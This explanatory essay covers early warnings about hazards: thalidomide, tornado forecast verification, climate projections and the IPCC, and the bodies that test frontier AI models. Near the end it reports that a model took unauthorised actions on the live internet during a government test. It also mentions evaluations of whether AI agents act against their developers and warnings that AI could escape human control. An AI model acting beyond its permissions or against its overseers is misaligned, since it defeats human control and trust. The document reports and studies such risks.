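# Early Warnings about Dangerous Technologies: Who Raises the Alarm, How Often They Are Right, and What Makes Governments Act

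## What an early warning is and who gives it

An early warning is a public or official statement that a harm may come, made while people can still prevent or reduce it. Scientists, employees, campaigners and public agencies have given such warnings about medicines, chemicals, nuclear plants, the burning of fossil fuels and artificial intelligence (AI). Some proved right, some proved wrong, and some are still unresolved. Many come from alarm-raisers, who are people or groups that lack the power to act on the warning and must persuade a company or government to do so.

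### The thalidomide case

The German firm Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957 and advertised it as completely safe. Doctors soon gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and firms marketed it in 46 countries. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations.

In September 1960 the American licence-holder, Merrell, applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval. Supervisors there expected no trouble from a sleeping pill, so they gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had started on 1 August. At the time, a drug was approved automatically unless reviewers objected within sixty days. In a memoir on the FDA's website, Kelsey recalls that all three reviewers (a chemist, a pharmacologist and herself) found gaps in the application, and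 that many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. She declared the application incomplete and did so again when Merrell resubmitted it.

Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after long use of thalidomide. She reasoned that if a few months of the drug could do that to an adult, nine months might harm a foetus. She asked Merrell for evidence on pregnancy. The company had one study, of women in late pregnancy, and was unwilling to run another, though it offered to print a caution on the label. On 30 November 1961 Merrell told her that Grünenthal was withdrawing the drug because of a possible link with birth defects. Kelsey admits she was very surprised. She had objected because nobody had shown the drug to be safe, and had never predicted missing limbs.

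Merrell had meanwhile given about 1,000 doctors 2.5 million tablets in what it called clinical trials, and more than 20,000 Americans had taken the drug, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Officials found 17 American children with birth defects. Congress passed a stricter drug law in 1962.

### Five stages, and how a warning fails at each

William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, and Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, made the connection between thalidomide and birth defects that Kelsey had not. Their warnings passed through five stages, and a warning can fail at any of them: detection, judgement (deciding that the evidence is strong enough to speak), publication, belief and action.

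The first child with thalidomide damage was born on 25 December 1956, about four and a half years before McBride suspected the drug, according to a 1992 lecture by Lenz reproduced in Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz*. Mothers struggled to remember what they had taken, or did not think a sleeping pill worth mentioning, while doctors considered genes, preservatives and radioactive fallout. Kelsey's FDA memoir describes how false information also misled a German researcher, H. Weicker, who wrote to American hospitals to ask whether they were seeing the same malformations. Only one centre was, in Cincinnati, Merrell's home city. Weicker wrongly believed that thalidomide was on sale across the United States, so the lack of cases seemed to clear the drug when it was in fact evidence against it. A gynaecologist may have warned Grünenthal as early as 1959, according to an Associated Press timeline (2012),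 but Vargesson treats the date at which the firm knew as disputed.

Lenz reached a judgement faster in Hamburg than McBride did in Sydney. On 11 and 12 November 1961 two families in a row mentioned Contergan, the German brand of thalidomide, to Lenz. On the 15th or 16th (accounts differ by a day) he telephoned Grünenthal and asked it to stop selling the drug. He had no proof, but according to Sydney University Press, 41 of the 46 mothers he had traced had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy. In Sydney, McBride had delivered three malformed babies within five weeks and wanted to run animal experiments to prove the link. John Newlinds, the hospital's medical superintendent, would not wait, and in June 1961 he ordered the drug out of the hospital pharmacy, as EDSITEment's *Sixty Years Ago, a Rash of Mysterious Birth Defects* recounts. McBride and Newlinds had the same evidence but different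 alarm thresholds. An alarm threshold is the strength of evidence at which someone gives a warning or acts on one, and it can be calculated with a formula from the harm that each of the two possible errors would do.

Lenz also told the firm that it had no right to keep selling the drug while it waited for proof, and that it should stop until someone had shown the drug to be safe. His demand is close to the precautionary principle. In several versions, this is the rule that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay in preventing serious harm.

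McBride drafted a paper for *The Lancet* in June 1961. The journal printed a short letter from him on 16 December, after thalidomide had left the German and British markets. Lenz spoke at a conference of paediatricians on 18 November but said only that a substance he did not name might be to blame. A listener went to the press, and the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* ran the story on 26 November.

It was harder to get people to believe the warning. When McBride telephoned the drug's Australian distributor in June, the sales manager found his theory preposterous, because the drug had been on sale abroad for years and surely someone would have noticed. Merrell's representative used the same argument on Kelsey. The argument is reasonable where someone collects reports of harm, but in 1961 almost nobody did. (Lenz cautioned that accounts of the distributor's reaction conflict and lack documents.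 Its British parent received the news from Australia only on 21 November.) Companies also supplied reassurance. In June 1961 a medical journal carried an article by a Cincinnati obstetrician, Ray Nulsen, which found thalidomide safe in late pregnancy. Nulsen later testified that Merrell's director of clinical research had written it, according to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*. Grünenthal went on denying the link for years, and Lenz came to suspect that it did so to weaken the legal case against it. If he was right, this was manufactured doubt, an organised effort by interested parties to make settled or strong evidence look uncertain.

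Action came last and was uneven. At a meeting on 24 November, Grünenthal's representatives agreed only to a warning label. Two days later, within hours of the newspaper story, the firm withdrew the drug. Pharmacies in Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Italy and Japan kept selling it for months. In December, Merrell sent its first warning letter only to the few dozen American doctors named in its application. It did not write to everyone who had received tablets until 21 February 1962.

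### Four possible outcomes

A suspected danger is either real or not, and someone either warns of it or stays silent, which gives four outcomes. The numbers in the table come from one of the oldest records of warnings, the tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Finley made twice a day in the 1880s for 18 regions of the United States. Stephenson (2000) reanalysed the forecasts in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*.

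| | Danger real | Danger not real |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | True warning: 28 | False alarm: 72 |
| No warning | Miss: 23 | Correct silence: 2,680 |

Statisticians call a false alarm a false positive and a miss a false negative. The same table can be used to score a government by replacing "warned" with "acted". A true warning that the government ignores still counts in the warner's favour, but it counts as a miss for the government.

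The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. In Finley's tornado forecasts it was 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6 per cent. The similarly named false alarm ratio is the share of alarms that turn out to be false, which in the same forecasts was 72 out of 100, or 72 per cent. The two figures differ so much because of the base rate, the share of all suspected dangers that are real. Tornadoes formed in 51 of Finley's 2,803 cases, or 1.8 per cent. Harmless cases outnumbered dangerous ones by 54 to one, so even a small rate of error among them produced more false alarms than true ones.

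Finley claimed that 96.6 per cent of his forecasts were correct. A critic, Gilbert, replied in 1884 that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have scored 98.2 per cent. That forecaster would also have missed all 51 tornadoes, 28 of which Finley predicted. Warnings can therefore be worth listening to even when most of them are wrong, if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

Even specialists mix up the two measures. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) gave the "false alarm rate" of US tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, because about three in four warnings were false. The share of warnings that are false is the false alarm ratio, and in 2009 they published a corrigendum, "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?". The 2007 paper was mainly about the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a warning because earlier ones proved false, and they doubted the conventional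 wisdom about it.

The table works only if someone can eventually tell which dangers were real. Self-defeating warnings make this difficult, because they are true but look false after people act on them and prevent the harm. If every country had refused thalidomide in 1957, there would have been no epidemic, and the refusals might now look like excessive caution about a sleeping pill. We can tell that Kelsey was right because other countries sold the drug. According to Sydney University Press, the malformations stopped at national borders, with more than 150 cases in Canada and almost none in the United States.

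### Who warns, and what they can see

A lone scientist or doctor works close to the evidence and can notice a pattern before it appears in statistics. But one person sees few cases, and the credit for noticing often belongs to several people. In Sydney, ward nurses saw the pattern first and told their supervisor, Patricia Sparrow, who told McBride. Lone scientists can publish a claim and stake their reputation on it, but they cannot take a product off the shelves and may have no protection. Grünenthal's representatives told Lenz that false accusations would have legal consequences, and they would not promise to keep his notes out of a lawsuit against him.

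Employees know things their company has not disclosed. The FDA learned how widely Merrell had distributed thalidomide only after the company withdrew its application, though someone in Merrell's sales department could have told the agency a year earlier. Employees who speak out risk losing their jobs, and outsiders may be unable to check their claims. Warning managers first is safer but often produces no action. In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser, gives the example of a data scientist who repeatedly told the credit agency Equifax that hackers could break in. Clarke says responsibility for acting was spread over several people, which led to inertia.

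Campaign groups seldom detect a hazard first, but they can collect cases, keep the subject in the news and press politicians for years, which a doctor with a practice to run can hardly do. Karl Schulte-Hillen, the father of a boy with thalidomide injuries, visited families with Lenz, and about 120 Canadian survivors later formed an association to oppose the approval of drugs that could harm pregnant women. A group that exists because of a danger also has a motive to keep believing in it, and its opponents will point this out.

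A warning institution is a permanent organisation whose job is to look for hazards and report them. It can pool reports that mean little individually. After thalidomide, regulators set up systems such as the "yellow card", on which doctors report suspected side effects (James Lind Library, *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*). Other institutions study past warnings. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), for example, collects cases in which neglect or misuse of the precautionary principle caused harm.

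Some institutions can also act, which set Kelsey apart from Lenz and McBride. She did not have to convince Merrell, because it could not sell the drug without her agency's approval. Warsh (2018) notes that the heroic version of the story, one woman against a corporation, leaves out the team around her and the new professional standards it applied. Institutions can also miss evidence. The FDA had about a dozen medical officers for new drugs, several of them half-time. It learned of the nerve damage, already well known in Europe, from a journal that arrived a month late, possibly because of a mail strike.

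### Why a storm is easier to warn about

Finley knew within a day whether each forecast was right, and he collected 2,803 results. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of weather researchers, says a forecast is like an experiment and is complete only when the forecaster finds out what happened. The group adds that scores for rare events need special care because the samples are small.

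A warning takes longer to confirm when the harm is slow to appear. Babies harmed by thalidomide were born within months of their mothers taking it, and the defect was so rare and so visible that a few cases stood out. The harm from another drug, diethylstilboestrol, took far longer to appear. The James Lind Library describes a young woman with a rare vaginal tumour whose mother suggested the cause was a medicine she had taken while pregnant two decades earlier. Someone who had warned against the drug at that time would have waited twenty years for the first evidence, and by then doctors would have prescribed it to many more women.

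One correct warning is also weak evidence that a person's later warnings will be right. McBride later claimed that Debendox, another morning-sickness drug, caused birth defects, and in 1993 the Australian authorities struck him off the medical register for falsifying data.

An unprecedented hazard has no past cases from which to estimate a base rate. Clarke uses the term "first occurrence syndrome" for the tendency to dismiss a disaster because nobody involved remembers one like it, and he cites the 2005 flooding of New Orleans. To tell sound warnings from scaremongering, he looks for recognised experts who share their data with colleagues and invite them to prove it wrong. This test screens out cranks, but it is weaker for a danger that has never occurred, because colleagues may lack the evidence to refute a mistaken warning. Clarke's best-known examples are also disasters that did happen,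 so they leave out any experts who passed the test and turned out to be wrong.

Climate scientists warn that carbon dioxide and other gases from human activity warm the planet over decades. They can check their projections against measured temperatures, and a standing institution, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), assesses the research. But they can't compare Earth with an identical planet without these emissions, whereas doctors could compare countries that sold thalidomide with the United States, where it was not on sale.

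AI safety advocates are researchers, current and former employees of AI companies, and campaigners who warn that advanced AI systems could escape human control or help people cause mass harm. Some have resigned or signed open letters to give this warning. The worst outcomes they describe have no precedent, so neither they nor their critics have a base rate for estimating how likely those outcomes are. Some developers have responded by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model at which they say they will add safeguards or stop.

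## How climate scientists detect a slow hazard and agree on what to say

Scientists had no second Earth for comparison, so they calculated the effect of carbon dioxide (CO2) long before they could measure it. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the planet by about 5 or 6°C. He expected this to take a very long time and thought cold countries would benefit, so he was not giving a warning.

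Nobody yet knew whether CO2 was building up in the air, since the oceans might have been absorbing whatever people emitted. In 1958 the American chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring it continuously, and within a few years his readings showed a steady rise. According to the climate physicist Stefan Rahmstorf (2015), President Lyndon Johnson's scientific advisers showed in 1965 that only about half of the CO2 from fossil fuels stayed in the air. Nature was therefore absorbing more CO2 than it released and could not be causing the increase. The advisers could not say how much warming would follow, because they lacked good enough models and computers.

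### The Charney report of 1979

In 1979 the White House science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences how much it could trust the newer climate models. Nine scientists, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, met for five days that July. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues asked how much the Earth would warm if CO2 doubled and the climate then had time to settle. They did not try to predict how much fuel people would burn, because they did not feel competent to judge that.

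Charney and colleagues calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would add about 4 watts of heating per square metre, give or take 25%. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The group looked for effects that might cancel this extra warming, such as more low cloud, and found none strong enough. The more realistic models gave between 2 and 3.5°C of warming. The group estimated 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way, which was a wider range than the models gave.

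Each doubling causes roughly the same warming, so a simple formula gives the effect of a smaller rise:

warming = S × log₂(C / C₀)

Here S is the warming per doubling of CO2, C₀ is the original concentration and C is the new one. The group put the concentration at about 290 parts per million before industrialisation and 334 in 1979. With S at 3°C, the formula gives 0.6°C of eventual warming from the CO2 already added, or between 0.3 and 0.9°C across the group's range for S.

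The word "eventual" matters because the deep ocean can absorb heat for decades, delaying the warming of the air. Charney and colleagues warned that people might notice nothing until a considerable change was inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that convened them, wrote in the foreword: "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

The group also estimated that CO2 would double by about 2030 if fuel use kept growing by 4 per cent a year. Fuel use grew more slowly, and in 2024 the concentration was about 425 parts per million, far short of a doubling. The group's estimate of the warming from a doubling has held up much better. In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate was still 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

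### Hansen's testimony of 1988

On 23 June 1988, during a severe American drought, James Hansen of NASA told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, made two claims of different strength. The first was that the world was about 0.4°C warmer than its 1950–1980 average. He put the probability of so large a warming by chance at 1 per cent, so he was 99 per cent confident that the trend was real. The second was that greenhouse gases were responsible, because the size and pattern of the warming resembled what models predicted, with the upper atmosphere cooling while the ground warmed. He called this "a very strong case" and said that, in his opinion, the greenhouse effect had been detected.

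People soon confused the two claims. In *Global Warming*, his testimony to a House subcommittee in May 1989, Schneider defended Hansen against misreporting but also applied the 99 per cent figure to the greenhouse explanation. Many journalists went further and reported that Hansen had blamed the drought on greenhouse gases, but he had told the senators that nobody could do that for a specific drought. When other researchers traced the drought to unusual temperatures in the Pacific, headline writers announced that the greenhouse effect was not responsible, though Hansen had never claimed it was.

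Some critics disputed the temperature record. Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the University of Virginia, argued that growing cities had warmed nearby thermometers and that there might have been little or no global warming. Schneider replied that Hansen's institute had found 0.8°C of warming in a century, and that a check against rural stations showed it had overstated the American trend by about 0.3°C. Even if the global record was overstated by the same amount, 0.5°C of warming remained.

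Schneider wanted more evidence than Hansen did before announcing detection, including another decade or two of measurements. But he wanted governments to act sooner, as insurance against a catastrophic loss, and acknowledged that this was a value judgement. Announcing detection and justifying a precaution require different amounts of evidence, but people arguing publicly about Hansen tended to treat the two standards as the same.

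### How the IPCC turns studies into a statement

The IPCC first met in November 1988. Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, had begun planning it before Hansen spoke. Its members are the governments it warns, which is unusual for a warning institution. Volunteer scientists write its assessments every five to seven years, and it does no research of its own.

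Governments and observer organisations nominate the authors. A bureau of scientists elected by governments then chooses among the nominees for expertise and a spread of countries. The 2021 report on physical science had 234 authors, so it is hard to dismiss as the opinion of one laboratory or nation. But assembling such a team is slow. The previous round of reports ended in 2023, and *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) dates the selection of authors for the next round to August 2025.

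IPCC authors send a first draft to outside experts and a second to experts and governments. They must answer every comment, and review editors check that they do. The 2021 report drew more than 78,000 comments. The review lets critics object before publication and makes mistakes more likely to be caught. It also requires a cut-off date, after which the authors may not use new studies, so a report can be out of date on a fast-moving subject when it appears.

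The authors then grade their findings. They express confidence on a five-step scale from very low to very high, according to how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Where they can put a probability on a result, they use fixed terms:

| Term | Probability | A finding that carried it |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | Human influence was the main cause of warming since the mid-20th century (2013) |
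| Very likely | 90–100% | Greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of that warming (2007) |
| Likely | 66–100% | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years (2001) |
| More likely than not | over 50% | Humans contributed to a trend towards more intense tropical storms (2007) |

The scale makes authors state how likely a finding is instead of relying on "may" and "could", and it lets readers see when the authors become more certain. In 2021, for example, they dropped the probability and called human influence on warming unequivocal. The terms are less clear to people who do not know the definitions. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed volunteers sentences from a report and found that the volunteers took "very likely" to mean a probability well below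 the scale's minimum of 90 per cent.

In the last step, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, with authors in the room. Delegates can soften or cut a sentence, but the authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, which do not go through this process. A government that has approved a finding cannot easily disown it later, but the need for consensus makes the summary less blunt. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted the conclusion that people were changing the climate, and after long argument the meeting agreed that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence. Hansen, who did not need anyone's agreement, had told the Senate much the same seven years earlier, with less evidence.

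### How past projections turned out

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched the observed rate of warming within the margin of error.

A projection can go wrong because the model misjudges the climate or because the modeller misjudges how much people will emit. To separate the two, Hausfather and his co-authors calculated how strongly each model responded to the heating it was given:

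implied response = F × (ΔT / ΔF)

ΔT is the projected warming, ΔF the assumed increase in heating from human causes, and F the heating from a doubling of CO2. If a modeller overestimates the growth in heating and the projected temperature rises too fast in proportion, the ratio is still right. Fourteen of the 17 projections agreed with observations on this test. Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 ran too warm largely because it assumed higher emissions of methane and chlorofluorocarbons than actually occurred. Emissions were lower partly because the ozone treaty restricted chlorofluorocarbons.

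Some of the projections came from scientists at the oil company Exxon. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collected those they made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63 and 83 per cent were accurate, depending on the measure, and the average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade. Exxon's scientists reached the same answer as academics, but had no motive to exaggerate the danger to win research money, as sceptics often allege academics do. Meanwhile, the company stressed the uncertainty in public, which is part of the history of manufactured doubt.

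The IPCC's projections of sea level were less accurate. In 2001 it projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006.

### The case that scientists understate

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues used the comparison that produced the sea-level figures to argue, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), that climate scientists lean towards caution. They called this "erring on the side of least drama", meaning that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, and so err more often in the reassuring direction. They reviewed earlier checks of IPCC projections and found that the projections had usually been about right or too low. An exception was the first assessment, in 1990, which projected more warming than occurred.

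Scientists who raise an alarm can face ridicule if the hazard does not appear. In January 1992 NASA scientists measured high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole might open that spring. The late winter turned out warmer than expected, the necessary clouds did not form, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a scientist at another US agency hinted at "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had a complete story. But the chemistry behind the warning was sound, and a hole comparable to some in the Antarctic did open over the Arctic after unusually prolonged cold in the winter of 2010–2011.

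The other main case concerns the West Antarctic ice sheet, which could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over centuries or millennia. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, satellites and field teams saw parts of the sheet changing much faster than the models could reproduce. The scientists writing the report assumed that ice flow would stay roughly constant and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea-level rise by 2100, with a note about what it left out. They could also have used the models with caveats, tried several rough estimates, or presented their total as a probable minimum. Several of them told Brysse and colleagues that the 2007 approach was the best judgement possible at the time. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres.

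Brysse and colleagues trace the bias toward understatement mainly to the values of science. Researchers prize restraint and distrust emotion, and a dramatic claim exposes them to ridicule from colleagues as well as political opponents. The convention of requiring 95 per cent confidence adds to the bias, because it reduces false positives but makes real effects easier to miss. Groups that must reach consensus also tend to drop the extremes. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse's team that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the published ones.

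Political attacks are another possible cause, but Brysse and colleagues doubt they are the only one. They point to the debate about the dinosaurs' extinction, in which no industry had a stake. Many geologists still resisted the idea of a meteorite impact, and some said they preferred familiar, gradual causes. The comparison makes the cultural explanation plausible, but it can't show how much of the sea-level error came from culture and how much from poor ice models.

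The evidence for the bias also covers few quantities and short periods, and several of the checks used overlapping data. Later data have weakened some of it. Brysse and colleagues cited the record loss of Arctic sea ice in 2012, but no summer from 2013 to 2025 broke that record. They also noted that CO2 emissions were following the highest scenarios, but that soon stopped being true. Sea level remains their best example. In 2021 the IPCC gave likely ranges for sea level rise by 2100 that ran from 0.28 to 1.01 metres, depending on emissions, and said it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres if emissions were very high.

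### Evidence of overstatement

Critics who think climate scientists exaggerate usually start with a scenario called RCP8.5. Climate modellers need assumptions about future emissions, and in 2011 researchers gave them four pathways, each numbered by the extra heating it would cause by 2100. RCP8.5, the highest, reached 8.5 watts per square metre, about twice the effect of doubling CO2. In 2013 the IPCC estimated that RCP8.5 would cause 4.3°C of warming by the end of the century.

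RCP8.5 assumed that governments would adopt no climate policy, and it lay near the 90th percentile of scenarios that made this assumption. Some researchers nevertheless presented it as "business as usual" (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, *Factcheck*). Detlef van Vuuren, a leading designer of such scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that it had never been a likely outcome. It required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100. Emissions roughly followed it until the early 2010s and then flattened, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, a middle pathway. A study that presents crop losses under RCP8.5 as the expected future will mislead readers even if its physics is correct.

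In April 2026 the field replaced the old scenarios. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) judged emissions as high as those of RCP8.5's successor "implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends. The new high scenario leads to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100 (range 2.5 to 4.4°C). Many of the lowest pathways have also become unrealistic because emissions did not fall in time. Warming in the new lowest scenario peaks at about 1.7°C.

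Chris Smith, a co-author, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was plausible in 2010 but that the world had since made it implausible by slowing the growth of emissions. If he is right, RCP8.5 was partly a self-defeating warning, meaning that it helped prevent the outcome it described. But cheap solar panels and batteries would have lowered emissions even if nobody had feared climate change, so the warnings were not the only cause.

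The new scenarios also have critics. *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, attacks the decision to release them without formally evaluating how plausible they are. In *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, Pielke counts 16 of the 29 creators of the scenario data as belonging to one or both of two European institutes. Van Vuuren and colleagues put their drafts through several rounds of outside review, but they concede that plausibility is a subjective judgement, and they assign no probabilities. The lack of probabilities is a weakness for anyone deciding how high to build a sea wall, because they need to know whether the top scenario has one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

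In May 2026, President Donald Trump wrote that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong, but the change does not support that conclusion. He made a similar claim after the UN climate talks in November. Yandell (2026), in *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'*, found that no UN climate group had withdrawn the science. The IPCC neither created nor retired RCP8.5.

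Some models also projected too much warming. The models built for the 2021 IPCC report gave a range of 1.8 to 5.6°C for the warming from a doubling of CO2. The IPCC compared the models with measured warming and with ancient climates, and concluded that the true figure was very likely between 2 and 5°C. It adjusted its temperature projections accordingly instead of averaging the models. Other researchers kept using the raw average, and Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Simulations*, warned that this exaggerated future warming.

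The panel's checks worked in that instance, but they have also let an exaggerated warning through. Its 2007 report on impacts included a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which came from a campaign group's publication rather than peer-reviewed research. The IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010. Schneider told Congress in 1989 that warming of several degrees within 50 years was more likely than not. At the 0.2 to 0.3°C per decade measured since, the total would be little more than one degree.

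These errors do not refute the least-drama thesis, because Brysse and colleagues were writing chiefly about the IPCC's assessments of physical science, where the caution about ice is well documented. The exaggeration came largely from studies of impacts, careless labels and individuals speaking in public. To correct for bias, a reader therefore needs to know which kind of document a number comes from.

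### The argument over reticence in 2025

Hansen has complained of "scientific reticence" since 2007 and returned to the subject in 2025. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated*, Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2025) argued that a doubling of CO2 would warm the planet by about 4.5°C. They thought the IPCC had underestimated how much air pollution used to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, and that cleaner air was now exposing the warming that pollution had masked. Several other climate scientists thought the estimate was too high. It is outside the IPCC's "likely" range but inside its "very likely" one, so the two sides disagree about both the physics and which part of an accepted range to emphasise.

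A month later, Spratt (2025) asked *Is scientific reticence hindering climate understanding?* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, citing both Hansen and Brysse and colleagues. He had co-written a 2018 report on the "understatement of existential risks". In 2013, Brysse and colleagues had said they knew of no pressure from environmentalists for scientists to be more dramatic that was comparable to the attacks on NASA. Such pressure now exists, including from Spratt and Hansen, though it is hard to tell whether it is as strong as those attacks.

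Schneider had described the dilemma decades earlier. Scientists must include every doubt and caveat, he wrote, but to win public support they have to simplify and offer "scary scenarios". Opponents quoted that passage for years as a confession, usually without its ending, where he said each scientist must find a balance between being effective and being honest, and that he hoped this meant being both. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether open advocacy reduces the public's trust in scientists.

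### The IPCC without the United States

The panel's more immediate problem is getting its next reports out. In February 2025 the Trump administration kept American delegates away from a meeting in Hangzhou, China. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* describes this as the first US absence in the panel's history. The administration also stopped funding the panel and nominated no authors, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*. In January 2026 it announced it was leaving the panel and more than 60 other organisations. The IPCC replied that participation was voluntary and that work on the reports would continue.

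The governments that remain disagree about timing. Under the Paris Agreement, countries will complete a formal review of climate progress, the global stocktake, in late 2028. Many want all three of the IPCC's main reports ready for it. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal in calling for the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to come later. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty". Supporters of a slower schedule argue that authors need a reasonable pace and that tying the reports to a negotiation would politicise the science.

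In October 2026, at a meeting in Addis Ababa, governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timetable for the panel's reports. They had narrowed the choice to four options. Two would deliver every report by October 2028, and the other two would leave one or two reports until 2029. They could not agree on a budget either. Because the panel decides by consensus, it is hard for a government to disown a summary once it is approved, but a few members can also hold up the panel's work.

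Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments met again online in early December, approved a budget for 2027 and put off the timetable until a March meeting in Singapore. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had said in April that the panel could publish all the reports by the end of 2028 only if governments decided on the timetable before the end of 2026. He welcomed the budget agreement as a sign of resilience. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on physical science, called the panel's announcement "misleading" and said that work could continue only under very difficult conditions.

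## Organisations that watch for dangerous AI

Most of the evidence about a new AI model belongs to the company that built it, including the model itself, its training records and the logs of what it did when employees used it. Unlike climate scientists, who can measure the air without an oil company's permission, outsiders who want to check a model for danger need the company to give them access, and few of the organisations that do this work can demand it.

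### Who they are

The British government set up the first state institute in 2023, initially as a task force with £100 million, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its researchers test whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons, and whether models could escape human control. Developers choose whether to share a model with the institute before release, because it is not a regulator. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and were running it without its usual safeguards against hacking. The institute's unusual access allowed it to see the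 behaviour, and the account it published reflected badly on its own test as well as on the model.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and directed it towards national security risks and the assessment of foreign models. It also works through voluntary agreements with developers. The European Union's AI Act goes further by allowing the European AI Office to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and impose fines.

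METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the best-known independent evaluator. It aims to inform the public about what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it assists the British institute and the European AI Office. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot study of the AI agents that four of those companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that such agents would act against their developers' wishes.

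Developers also test their own models, usually against capability thresholds. Anthropic sets out its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023 and calls a "voluntary framework".

Two international bodies review AI research but do not test models. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly summary report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it.

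| Organisation | Who pays | What it can examine | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British government, about £66 million a year in 2025 | Models that developers agree to share, and public ones | None |
| CAISI | US government | Models that developers agree to share, and public ones | None under its 2025 mandate |
| METR | Donors; developers supply free use of models | Whatever a developer agrees to show | None |
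| Developers' own safety teams | The developer | Potentially everything the company has | Whatever management grants |
| International AI Safety Report | British government, which runs the secretariat | Mostly published research | None |
| UN scientific panel | The UN, which supplies a secretariat | Mostly published research | None |

The most independent bodies have the least access to information about the company they examine, and the company's own employees have the most. In the thalidomide case, Kelsey was independent and had the power to keep the drug off the market.

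### One test from start to finish

A capability threshold is only useful if someone can tell when a model has reached it. Anthropic described one attempt to do this in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety document published with the model in May 2025. The company feared that the model could help someone without specialist training acquire a biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that directly, so as a proxy Anthropic gave novices up to two days to write a plan. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards switched off.

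Outside experts graded the plans. The internet group scored 25 per cent on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, each with a margin of 13 points either way. Dividing the second score by the first gives the "uplift", the factor by which the model improved the result:

uplift = 63 / 25 ≈ 2.5

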